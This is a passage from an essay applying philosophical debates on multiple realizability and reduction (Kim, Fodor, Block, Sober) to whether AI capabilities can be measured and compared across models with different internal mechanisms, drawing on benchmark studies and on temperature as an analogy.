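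The fourth premise comes from Kim's opponents. Fodor argued in 1974 that the realizers of a mental state are too varied for their disjunction to appear in laws. Kim replied that pain occurs exactly when one of its realizers does, so if the disjunction is too varied for laws, pain should be too. Block presents this as a dilemma. If pain and the disjunction are both kinds, Fodor loses his reason for rejecting the disjunction in a bridge law. If neither is, there is no general science of pain to protect from reduction. Block adds that the argument depends on an objective notion of evidence, since a researcher who doesn't know that two properties always occur together could reasonably project one and not the other.

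According to Kim, the two arguments are closely related. Causal powers involve laws, and laws have to be projectible, so a property that doesn't support projection can't be a causal kind.

The inference is weaker than it looks, because the first premise allows for degrees. Two things can differ in many causal powers and still share the ones we care about, like the iron bar and the bag of sand that balance the same weight. A disc network and a torus network can give the same answers, so they share at least those effects. Kim could answer that these effects are just what we mean by adding, and that a kind must support generalizations beyond its definition.

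### A disjunction, or only a concept

Kim offered two ways to understand a general property after local reduction. The first is to identify it with the disjunction of its realizers. Kim thought that functionalists who define pain as "having some property that fills the role" had already accepted this. If only three properties fill the role, then having a property that fills it is the same as having the first, the second or the third.

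On this option, to be able to add is to have the circle mechanism, a suitable set of rules of thumb, a table of stored answers, or anything else that produces correct sums. Training a network that adds in a new way would lengthen the list of known realizers but wouldn't change the property, since the disjunction already includes every possible realizer. Two networks that add by different methods would share a real property of their weights and activations, but knowing that a network has it wouldn't tell us which mechanism it uses.

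Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, is less suspicious of disjunctions than Fodor or Kim. The law that water boils above 100 °C at a certain pressure covers 101 °C, 102 °C and so on, so it could also count as disjunctive. Sober accepts that water boils by the same process at all these temperatures, while the realizers of a mental state work in different ways, but he doesn't see why this prevents a disjunction from appearing in a law. Suppose researchers explain why circle networks can add numbers written as words, then why networks with rules of thumb can, and so on for every possible realizer of addition. It would follow that every network that can add can also add numbers written as words. Sober thinks such a derivation makes a general law less mysterious, even if it contains "or" many times.

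Kim's second option is to keep the general concept but give up the general property. Concepts are tied to the meanings of words, while properties are features of things in the world. Socrates had the concept of water but not the concept of H₂O, although being water and being H₂O are arguably the same property. People share a useful concept of jade, which they apply to stones with a certain colour and hardness, but these stones don't all belong to a single mineral kind.

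Similarly, "can add" would be a description with clear criteria, true of both the network that uses circles and the one that stores answers. But the property that made it true would be different in each network.

Kim put pain in the same category as jade, tables and adding machines. There are no scientific laws about tables as such, but tables still exist, and he insisted that the lack of laws about pain as such is not like discovering that there are no witches. A mechanical adding machine and an electronic one do the same job, but knowing how to repair the first is little help with the second.

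Kim didn't recommend either option and expected most people to find both troubling. He thought anyone who wanted a psychology for all species could have one by joining the psychologies of each, but he warned, "be careful, above all, with your inductions".

We lose little by taking either option for two-digit addition, because the tests can cover every case. But for reasoning, people want to know whether a model that reasons well on today's tests will also reason well on problems nobody has tried, and both options put that kind of projection in doubt. The second option also needs clear criteria for applying the concept, and there are none for reasoning as a whole.

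### What all the instances have in common

Ned Block had objected to species-by-species reduction in 1980. He thought it avoided the main question of what the pains of dogs and people have in common that makes them all pains. Derk Pereboom and Hilary Kornblith developed the objection. They argued that if pain has a separate reduction in each species, pains in different species have nothing in common, so the proposal is a form of eliminativism, the view that there is no such thing as pain.

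Kim answered that all pains share a role, because each is an instance of some property with the right pattern of causes and effects. He conceded that they may have nothing in common apart from this pattern. But functionalists who believe in multiple realization have to say the same, since they define pain by its role so that its realizers can differ.

This is a good answer to why we call two networks adders. Both give the right sums, which is all the definition requires. But the question has another reading. Block recounts an example that Fodor took from the slogan of an American cereal: "What makes Wheaties the breakfast of champions?" One answer is that many champions eat it, which is what the slogan means. A nutritionist might instead point to its vitamins. Kim's answer to Block's question is of the first kind, and he thinks there is no answer of the second kind for pain. For networks,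 an answer of the second kind would have to identify something that explains why they all add correctly. That could be a shared circuit or something common to how they were trained.

### Fodor's reply

Block reports that Fodor, responding to Kim in 1997, distinguished between closed and open disjunctions. "Jadeite or nephrite" is closed, because no other substance could be jade. The list of realizers for pain is open, because a creature made of silicon could feel pain, even if none does. Fodor thought Kim's argument depended on ignoring this difference.

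The list of realizers for addition is open too, since there may be ways of adding that no network has learned. But Block thinks the distinction helps Kim. If we can't project from jadeite to one other known mineral, we have even less reason to project from known realizers to an unlimited range of unknown ones.

Sober describes a second argument from the same period, about choosing between hypotheses. Suppose that all the networks researchers have studied add with either circles or rules of thumb, and that all of them can also subtract. One hypothesis is that networks with either of these mechanisms can subtract. A stronger one is that both mechanisms realize the ability to add, and that any network with this ability can subtract. Fodor held that, other things being equal, scientists should prefer the strongest hypothesis compatible with the evidence. On this view, they should accept the stronger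 hypothesis as a law about adding in general.

Sober objects that the two hypotheses aren't rivals, since someone who accepts the weaker one can still ask whether the stronger one is also true. Preferring stronger claims also seems to let us attach an irrelevant claim to a well-confirmed one, although Fodor believed a more careful version of the rule would avoid this. Even if we accept the general law, a lower-level theory might still explain it. Networks raise a further problem, because one that stores its answers might be unable to subtract, and the evidence about the other two mechanisms doesn't rule this out.

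Loewer (2009) takes its title, *Why is there anything except physics?*, from a question raised in Fodor's reply. Loewer reads Fodor as asking how the special sciences can have autonomous laws if physics is fundamental and complete, and finds that Fodor wavers between a claim about knowledge and a claim about the world. The claim about the world needs some explanation of why very different mechanisms obey the same law, because otherwise their agreement looks like a coincidence.

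### Does local reduction eliminate what it reduces?

Esfeld and colleagues argue that local reduction eliminates the general property. It replaces "pain" with concepts such as "pain in humans" and "pain in octopuses", which combine a psychological criterion with a biological one. Psychologists can't define these concepts in purely psychological terms, and no one can use them to explain why the original concept worked for both humans and octopuses, since the two have nothing relevant in common physically. Esfeld and colleagues quote Kim's 1999 conclusion that such a property "has been reduced – eliminatively".

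They think a successful science should not have to accept this. Classical genetics made many correct predictions with a general concept of the gene, which would be surprising if the concept were only a convention. They instead divide the general role into functional sub-types, which biologists can define without mentioning molecules.

The argument from successful predictions applies less clearly to AI. It's hard to name a general theory of how models reason that has predicted anything like as well as genetics has. The argument applies better to addition, since researchers can at least state and test general claims about how networks learn it. If such claims hold for networks with very different mechanisms, it will be harder to dismiss the general capability as a convention.

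Temperature is a useful comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it has different realizers in different physical states. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but molecules in a solid can only vibrate, so its realizer there is different. A plasma has no intact molecules, and even a vacuum can have a temperature. Physicists still use temperature in general laws, such as the law that heat flows from hotter things to colder ones, whatever they are made of. By Kim's argument, it should instead have split into several kinds.

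A defender of Kim could reply that statistical physics has a single definition of temperature, based on how a system's entropy changes with its energy. Temperature would then survive because physicists found something more abstract that all the cases share. A general ability to add might survive similarly if researchers found one account that covered adding with circles, rules of thumb and stored answers.

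### General and detailed explanations

Putnam thought general explanations were better than detailed ones, which would be a reason to keep the general capability even after researchers understood every circuit. In his example, a square peg slightly less than an inch wide fits through a square hole one inch wide, but not through a round hole one inch in diameter. He held that the right explanation cites the sizes and shapes. A description of all the particles would include much irrelevant detail, and it wouldn't apply to a peg made of something else.

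Sober replies that generality and depth are both virtues of an explanation, and that there is "no objective rule" about which to prefer. For example, the sizes and shapes of two pegs explain why they behave alike despite being made of different materials, while the particles in a peg explain why it is rigid.

Sober also explains how a general statement can be true while hiding differences that matter. Suppose that P has two realizers, A₁ and A₂, which lead to an effect Q with different probabilities. The probability of Q given P is then a weighted average:

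Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) × Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) × Pr(A₂ | P)

In Sober's smoking example, two ingredients of smoke might carry different risks of cancer. For networks, let P be the ability to add two-digit numbers and Q the ability to add three-digit numbers. Suppose 90% of the networks that have P through a general method also have Q, compared with 10% of those that rely on stored answers. If half of the networks with P use each method, the probability of Q given P is 50%. If 80% use a general method, the probability is 74%.

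Either figure could help someone choosing a network at random, but neither describes any particular network, and both change whenever developers start training networks differently. Sober notes that a statement like this may not be a law if laws must hold at all times.

But Sober also rejects the view that general explanations are always worse. In evolutionary biology, an organism's fitness can depend on very different physical traits, yet biologists use fitness in successful models of how altruism evolves. Sober distinguishes explaining a fact from deciding which theory to believe. When a unified theory fits the data about as well as several separate ones, we can often expect it to predict new data better. So we have reason to look for general claims about capabilities, even if we prefer more detailed explanations of individual AI models.

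### Training as a reason for similar behaviour

Kim assumes that if two systems have different mechanisms, we have no reason to expect them to be alike beyond the role they share. Block challenges this assumption, and his challenge is especially relevant to trained networks.

Block argues first that the laws of nature limit what can fill a role. Block calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups in Disney films can talk and think, but a real teacup doesn't have enough structure to do so. Second, some processes push different systems towards the same result. Natural selection has produced eyes more than once, children learn to understand fractions in different ways, and designers make pens from many materials, none of which dissolve in ink. Block thinks these processes produce only superficial similarities by themselves, so there are no deep laws of pens. But when there are few ways to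 do something, selection has to produce one of them, and the results may be similar in deeper ways too.

This leads Block to distinguish two sorts of property. The first sort is due to selection, learning or design, working within the limits set by nature. For example, when animals or people learn a response to one thing, they tend to respond the same way to similar things. The psychologist Roger Shepard found that this tendency falls off exponentially as the things become less similar, in subjects as different as pigeons judging colours and people judging Morse code. Block would expect the same curve in another evolved creature, and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

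Other properties are specific to one realizer. During the Second World War, some pilots in unpressurized planes felt pain from old dental work as their sinuses expanded. This pain is probably a by-product of how the human nervous system is wired, so we have little reason to expect it in Martians.

Block concludes that being a kind is a matter of degree and depends on what we want to project. Even jade projects slightly, since there must be some limits on what can look like jade. In *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, Robertson (2021) similarly argues that the autonomy of higher-level sciences comes in degrees, and that people who overlook this either demand complete independence or dismiss autonomy as an illusion.

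Block doesn't discuss the training of neural networks, so applying the argument to them is an extension. A training objective penalizes wrong answers whatever mechanism produces them, much as selection works against eyes that see badly. Shared data may have a similar effect, because the networks learn from the same common sums and errors. Similar training could therefore explain why two networks behave alike even if their circuits differ, though each circuit would still explain why its own network gives the right answers. If so, it would be reasonable to project some results from one network to the other.

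Modular addition has examples of both sorts of property. McCracken and colleagues found that the number of frequencies grew logarithmically in most kinds of network they trained, and this growth comes from a limit of the kind Block describes. The errors that Model A made with only one circle are peculiar to its realizer, so we shouldn't project them to every network that can add. *Convergent Evolution* also fits Block's view that selection has deeper effects when there are fewer options, since the networks' representations varied less when the task allowed fewer options.

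Kim's supporters could reply that training mainly enforces correct answers, which are already part of the role. Appealing to training would answer his argument only if training also made networks alike in some further way, such as having similar error rates on rare numbers or a similar loss of accuracy as numbers get longer. Researchers could test this by comparing networks that have different mechanisms but the same training data, then changing the data and checking whether their errors change in the same way.

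Even if they do, the similarity may not extend beyond the conditions that training covered. The training objective does not directly constrain a network's answers to inputs unlike any in its training data. Those answers depend on the network's mechanism, and different mechanisms may give different answers. The argument therefore supports projecting from one network to another on familiar kinds of input, but not on very unfamiliar ones, where people often most want a prediction.

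Block also warns that it's easy to invent evolutionary explanations. For example, pain might distract us because this makes us deal with its cause, but someone running from a bear with a sprained ankle would do better not to be distracted. One could just as easily claim that a training objective favours whatever networks happen to do. AI researchers have an advantage, though, because they can change the objective and retrain the network.

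Finally, Block suggests separating causation from projectibility, which Kim had linked. We can predict a lot about an unfamiliar pen from the pens we know, but that doesn't mean being a pen causes anything. In the same way, "can add" might be a good basis for predictions even if the cause of each correct answer is always a particular circuit, so Kim could be right about causes but wrong about projectibility.

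### Why the mechanism still matters

McGrath and Russin (2024) argue in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning* that even if the general capability survives, it doesn't follow that researchers can study it without looking inside networks. They accept that multiple realization supports ontological autonomy, which means that psychological states are not identical to types of physical state. But they deny that it supports methodological autonomy, which means that psychologists can and must study the mind independently of its realizers.

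Their example is chess. People can play it with plastic pieces, with coconuts in the sand or on a computer, so being a pawn doesn't depend on shape or material. Someone who knows the rules and wants to study strategy can ignore the material, but someone working out the rules by watching could learn a lot from the pieces. If all the pieces in the front row have the same size and shape, they probably move the same way. This clue is useful even though coconuts might not provide it.

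McGrath and Russin think both sides of the debate wrongly assume that multiple realization would make the realizers irrelevant. In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks could at best implement the symbolic systems psychologists had already described, so psychologists could learn little from the networks. Psychologists have learned a great deal from neuroscience, and Bechtel and Mundale concluded from this that mental states are not multiply realized.

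We know what counts as a correct sum before we examine any network, so addition is like chess for someone who knows the rules. With reasoning, we are more like the person who is still working out the rules. McGrath and Russin point out that researchers usually begin with only a partial description of a cognitive ability, and may revise it after studying a network that has the ability. For example, if researchers found that a model solves logic puzzles and plans journeys with unrelated mechanisms, they would have a reason to test these as two capabilities rather than assume that success at one predicts success at the other.

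## What local reductions allow when models are compared

### Three kinds of comparison

Kim warned against generalizing from one structure type to another, but not every comparison between models involves a generalization. If we have two models that can add, we might want to know:

- which of them gets more answers right on a particular test,
- how well each will do on sums we haven't tested, or
- how much of the ability to add each one has.

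A comparison of test scores doesn't require a shared realizer. Both models have to answer the same questions under the same conditions, with enough questions to rule out luck. If one model then gets 95% of two-digit sums right and the other gets 90%, the first did better, whatever mechanisms they use.

A prediction about new tasks needs evidence that connects them with the tested ones. Sometimes this evidence comes from the same model. If its accuracy has fallen steadily as sums got longer, we can extend the trend to longer sums without assuming that any other model is similar. But testers often rely on other models. They may reason that models that score 90% have usually managed a certain job, so a new model with that score probably will too. This works only if the new model resembles the earlier ones in some relevant way. A shared realizer would be enough, and if Block is right about selection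 and learning, similar training might be enough on familiar kinds of input.

To compare amounts, we need a single quantity that both models have and a test that measures it the same way in both. This is the most demanding kind of comparison, and people often make it without noticing, for example when they call a model twice as good at mathematics as its predecessor.

### An invented example

Suppose that two models each get 90% of two-digit sums right. Model A uses a general procedure. It adds one column at a time and carries where necessary, but it gets each column right only about 95% of the time. Model B uses a set of heuristics that cover most two-digit sums and few longer ones. All the figures here are invented:

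| Length of the numbers | Model A (general procedure) | Model B (heuristics) |
|---|---|---|
| Two digits | 90% | 90% |
| Four digits | 81% | 12% |
| Six digits | 73% | 1% |

Model A's scores follow from its procedure. If errors in different columns are independent, its chance of getting a sum right is about 0.949ⁿ, where n is the number of columns.

The models do equally well on two-digit sums, and A does far better on four-digit sums. We can establish both facts without knowing how either model works.

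Predictions are riskier. Testers who had studied only models like A would expect Model B to get 81% of four-digit sums right, which is 69 percentage points too high. Knowing B's mechanism would prevent this mistake, but so would testing B on a few dozen four-digit sums.

It is harder to say how much of the ability to add each model has. Suppose B's developer trains it further on two-digit sums, which raises its score on them to 98% and changes nothing else. B now leads A by 98% to 90% on a test of two-digit sums, but A leads by 85.5% to 55% on a test with equal numbers of two-digit and four-digit sums. We can't determine from the meaning of "addition" which test measures how much of the ability each model has.

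Models that share A's procedure can be compared by their accuracy per column. A model that got 97.5% of columns right would score about 95%, 90% and 86% at the three lengths, so this number is enough to compare it with A on sums of any length. Model B doesn't add by columns, so it has no such number. A shared realizer can therefore provide a scale for comparison, but only among the models that share it.

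### Designing tests with functional sub-types

We can tell Models A and B apart by testing them on four-digit sums, without looking inside them. Esfeld and colleagues argue that we should be able to tell any two realizers of one role apart in a similar way, and they use this to improve on Kim's local reductions.

Their main example is the gene. Two DNA sequences count as different realizers only if they differ in how they bring about the gene's effects. Such a difference must have side effects, or no instrument could detect it. For example, two sequences might interact differently with other molecules in the cell while producing the same blossom colour. Esfeld and colleagues argue that there is always some possible environment in which the side effects make a difference that biologists can describe without mentioning molecules, such as a difference in how well the plants survive.

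Biologists can use these differences to refine the role. For each version of the gene, they can describe how likely it is to contribute to an organism's fitness in different environments, which is called its reaction norm. A functional sub-type combines the original role with one reaction norm. If F₁ is a sub-type and P₁ is the only kind of realizer that fills it, then:

F₁ ↔ P₁

This two-way link lets biologists derive laws about F₁ from laws about P₁. To recover the general concept of the gene, they ignore the side effects and keep the role that all the sub-types share. Unlike Kim's "pain in humans", F₁ can be defined using only terms from the higher-level theory.

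Returning to the general concept gives us back a concept that applies to every sub-type, but only the laws that hold for all of them. If we ignore what Models A and B do with long sums, all they have in common is their accuracy on short ones, which doesn't help us predict how a third model will handle long ones. Esfeld and colleagues believe the shared role is more than a convention because natural selection acts on it, an argument close to Block's.

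Still, the idea suggests a way of designing tests:

1. Describe two mechanisms that could both produce the right answers on the usual test.
2. Work out some inputs for which they should lead to different answers or different kinds of error.
3. Try these inputs on networks whose mechanisms researchers have already identified by intervention, to check that the results differ as expected.
4. Give the same inputs to new models, and group the models by their results.

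In the invented example, accuracy at each length corresponds to the reaction norm. One sub-type would be models that can add but lose the same proportion of their accuracy with each extra digit. We could then use results from some models in this group to predict how another will do. Researchers have already taken some of these steps. Those who tested BERT wrote examples on which its suspected shortcuts would give wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues tested their account of GPT-2 small on passages with two repeated names.

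The method fails if two networks give the same answer to every possible input. XOR has only four inputs, and two networks that get all four right may still work differently. Disc and torus networks can both get every sum modulo 59 right, so their answers should differ only after researchers remove all but one circle. Esfeld and colleagues could count this intervention as an unusual environment, but a sub-type that we can define only by changing a network's internals is no longer purely behavioural.

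Results can also differ for reasons other than the mechanism. A model with a general procedure might fail on four-digit sums because its tokenizer splits longer numbers into pieces, while a model with heuristics might do well because its training data contained many such sums. Once testers publish the revealing inputs, developers may train on them, and the test will no longer separate the two mechanisms. The test can also distinguish only mechanisms that somebody has thought of, so a third mechanism could produce the same results as one of the first two.

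Another problem is deciding when to stop dividing networks into sub-types. Networks trained with different seeds will probably make slightly different mistakes, so a detailed enough test could give every network its own sub-type. Esfeld and colleagues count only differences in the mechanism that produces the main effects, but researchers still have to choose how finely to describe that mechanism. The method is hard even to begin applying to reasoning, because researchers know too little about which mechanisms to compare.

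### Whether test items work the same way in different models

A simpler approach is to look for revealing items in tests that already exist. Psychologists do this with tests for people. An item shows differential item functioning if people from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly even though they are equally able. If the test as a whole measures the same thing in each group, psychologists call it measurement invariant. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving human tests to AI systems, quotes a definition that Meredith proposed in 1993:

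F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the test result, ξ is the ability, g is the group, and F is the distribution of results. The equation means that once we know someone's ability, knowing their group doesn't change the results we should expect. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), researchers can't interpret a difference between two groups' scores as a difference in the underlying trait until they have established a fairly strong form of invariance.

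For example, suppose the invented models take a test with 69 two-digit sums and 8 four-digit sums. Model A gets 81% of the four-digit sums right and the retrained Model B gets 12%, so those eight items function very differently in the two models. Yet both models would average about 89% on the whole test and look equally able.

To look for such items, researchers first have to match the groups by ability, which they usually estimate from the same test. But *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared versions of tests in several languages and found no clear way to match the groups, because the language itself affected how well models did overall.

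In *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, Paquin and Jain (2026) analyzed the answers of 1,000 open-weight models to MMLU, a popular benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. They sorted the models into ten ability bands and compared each of three families with Llama models in the same band. They flagged 42.9% of the questions for Mixtral, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. For each family, the share was more than seven percentage points higher in science and mathematics than in other subjects.

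These shares are large, but the 1,000 models included only 50 combinations of base family and size. Many were variants of the same few base models, so some of the differences may come from accidents of one training run that its variants inherited. There was also a good deal of agreement between early and recent models. Question difficulty for 99 early models correlated at 0.83 with question difficulty for 606 recent ones, and the highest correlation the data allowed was about 0.97.

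Paquin and Jain also warn that choosing the 50 best models by total score would leave out about 22% of the 50 best at science and mathematics. This is little evidence about those subjects in particular, because when they instead chose 19 of the 57 subjects at random, the average share left out was just as high.

In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) measured how much such items affect rankings. They used five benchmarks and five model families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Phi). After adjusting for ability, they estimated how much each question favoured one family over another, and kept the half of the questions with the smallest differences. They split the models by the account that had published them, chose the questions using models from half of the accounts, and then rescored the models from the other half.

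The overall rankings changed little, with only 2.5–4.2% of all model pairs from different families swapping places. But many leaderboards separate models by less than one percentage point, and such close pairs were much less stable. On four of the five benchmarks, 31–47% of these close pairs swapped places, 17–29 percentage points more than with a random selection of comparable questions. On the fifth, WinoGrande, the selected questions had no more effect than random ones.

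Questions that strongly favoured one family in half of the data tended to do so in the other half too, so the differences between families were not just noise. But no family benefited on every benchmark, and a search for common features among the questions found nothing reliable. Zheng and Yang caution that a family name covers architecture, training and data all at once.

Differential item functioning is therefore weak evidence about realizers. One model family may do better on a question because its training data included the relevant textbook, even if all the families recall facts by the same mechanism. The absence of such items doesn't establish a shared realizer either, since two networks that get every sum right will show no differences even if they add in different ways. These studies do establish that a half-point lead applies only to one set of questions, and that we shouldn't treat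 it as a difference in a general capability without further evidence.

### How well a common factor predicts new results

Despite these differences, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories. Epoch AI also notes that correlations are higher when the data cover a long period, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

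Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this pattern to put models and benchmarks on one scale. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It assumes that the score of model m on benchmark b is

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α_b is 1, a model two units higher scores 88%. Ho and colleagues fitted all the C_m, D_b and α_b values at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, the index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks.

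An index can be expected to fit the scores that went into it, so a better test is whether it predicts something else. Ho and colleagues used theirs to predict models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people need, at which its success rate falls to a chosen level. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and used the rest for validation. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the median individual benchmark with enough data explained 62%.

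Other studies found that a few numbers can summarize many results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) analysed scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two factors accounted for most of the pattern in them. A small set of tests predicted much of a model's performance on the others. The paper warns that later models may not fit this pattern.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that when researchers apply the usual psychological methods to language models, the general ability they find is often a proxy for the number of parameters. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences several capabilities, which influence the scores, with some measurement error. It predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method that did not separate size from capability in this way.

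In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rated more than 16,000 questions on 18 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of social science. For each of 15 language models, they trained a program to predict from these ratings which questions the model would get right. They then tested how often the program gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The program did so an average of 84% of the time for the kinds of question used in training, 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks.

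These last results don't count against Kim, because each program learned from one model and made predictions about the same model. The time horizon results are more of a challenge, because data from some models were used to predict the results of others from several developers. If different mechanisms gave us no reason to project from one model to another, and these models had different mechanisms, the predictions should have failed.

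Kim could reply that the models have similar mechanisms. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on measuring AI progress, similarly attributes the common factor to language models' similarity to one another. It predicts a much weaker factor if people took the models' benchmarks or the models took human intelligence tests. The circuit experiments found both similarities and differences between networks, but they covered narrow tasks. The index studies didn't examine mechanisms, so they don't show whether the predictions succeeded because the models share realizers or despite differences in their realizers.

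A third explanation is that the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" world and distinguishes it from a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves performance on many tasks. Scores would rise together in both worlds.

The post offers some evidence for the contingent world. The largest component in the data captured about half of the variation in scores. A second, much smaller component separated out models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five models on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This fits Anthropic's focus on coding agents, although the component was only borderline statistically significant.

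In the contingent world, predictions would depend on what developers choose to train. The index might work well for years and then fail for a model from a developer with different priorities, much as the prediction for Model B failed. So the studies count against Kim's pessimism about induction across models, but only for models trained in similar ways and for tasks that developers care about. Researchers could learn more by checking whether the index predicts less accurately for models with unusual architectures or training data.

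### What makes temperature comparable

An index can predict well without measuring an amount of anything. Temperature is a useful test case because it does let us compare amounts on one scale, even though its realizers differ between gases, solids and the radiation in empty space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several philosophers, including Patricia Churchland and Clifford Hooker, who used temperature to argue that a reduction can succeed separately in each domain.

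Thermal equilibrium makes it possible to compare the temperatures of objects made of different materials. When two objects are in contact, heat flows from the hotter to the colder until they reach equilibrium. If a cup of tea and a metal bar are each in equilibrium with the same thermometer, they are also in equilibrium with each other. The same is true of any other objects. So "having the same temperature" is a consistent relation between all objects, and different thermometers will show the same one of two objects to be hotter. People could establish this by experiment before they knew what heat was.

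Equilibrium alone doesn't determine how large a degree is. Physicists solved this problem by considering an ideal engine that takes in heat Q₁ from a hot object and gives off heat Q₂ to a cold one. According to thermodynamics, the ratio depends only on the two temperatures:

Q₁/Q₂ = T₁/T₂

The result is the same whatever substance the engine uses, so it makes sense to call one object twice as hot as another on the Kelvin scale.

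The general definition from statistical physics suggests an objection: all these systems may share a realizer after all. The entropy S of a system measures how many arrangements of its parts are compatible with its energy E. Temperature is defined by how fast entropy rises with energy while volume and other external conditions stay fixed:

1/T = dS/dE

This also explains equilibrium. If a small amount of energy δ passes from an object at temperature T₁ to one at T₂, the first loses entropy of about δ/T₁ and the second gains about δ/T₂. The total entropy rises if T₁ is higher than T₂, so heat flows from the hotter object to the colder one. Once the temperatures are equal, the total can't rise any further.

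The objection is right that gases, solids and radiation share something, namely a relation between energy and the number of arrangements. But different parts produce this relation in each system. The arrangements involve the positions and speeds of molecules in a gas, vibrations in a solid, and electromagnetic waves in empty space. Whether the relation counts as a realizer depends on how finely we describe realizers. Either way, comparing amounts requires something in common that explains why one scale works, but this can be much more abstract than a shared mechanism.

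### What a counterpart for capabilities would need

A scale for capabilities would first need something like thermal equilibrium. Connected models don't exchange capability the way touching objects exchange heat, so the nearest equivalent is a tie on a test. For a scale of addition, two models that tie on one good test would have to tie on every other good test, just as two objects that match on one thermometer match on all of them. Models A and B fail this condition because they tie on two-digit sums but not on longer ones. Real language models seem to meet it only roughly. Their overall rankings are fairly stable, but close pairs often swap places when the questions change.

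The scale would also need a unit that represents the same difference in capability at every point. As *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out, the Epoch Capabilities Index gets its unit from the curve in its equation. On a benchmark with α_b = 1, rises from 27% to 50% and from 50% to 73% each count as one unit. Other curves could fit the data equally well but would make some gaps larger relative to others. This is a more serious problem than an arbitrary zero. GPT-5's value on the index has changed from about 2.7 to 150, but that rescaling is as harmless as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

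If α_b were the same for every benchmark, each extra unit would multiply a model's odds of success by the same factor on all of them, so the unit would have a clear meaning. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way. But the factor would apply only to the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and a model with twice the odds isn't necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

Zhou and colleagues propose scales that avoid some of these problems. They rate the demands of a question from written descriptions of each level, without using any model's results. A model's ability is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time, so adding other models to the study doesn't change it. They call these ratio scales, on which zero means no ability. But people wrote the descriptions, and a language model applied them. It isn't clear why level 4 should be twice level 2, since nothing here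 corresponds to the engine that fixed the Kelvin scale. There are also 18 scales, so one model can be ahead in logic and behind in knowledge without having more capability overall.

A counterpart to the statistical definition of temperature would be harder still to find. It would be a property that researchers could calculate from the weights of any network, whatever its mechanism, and that determined how difficult a task the network could do. The number of frequencies in a modular addition network is a partial example. In both disc and torus networks, the right answer's lead over the others should grow with this number, so we could use it to compare the two kinds of network. But a network that had stored the answers might have no frequencies to count, even if it never made a mistake.
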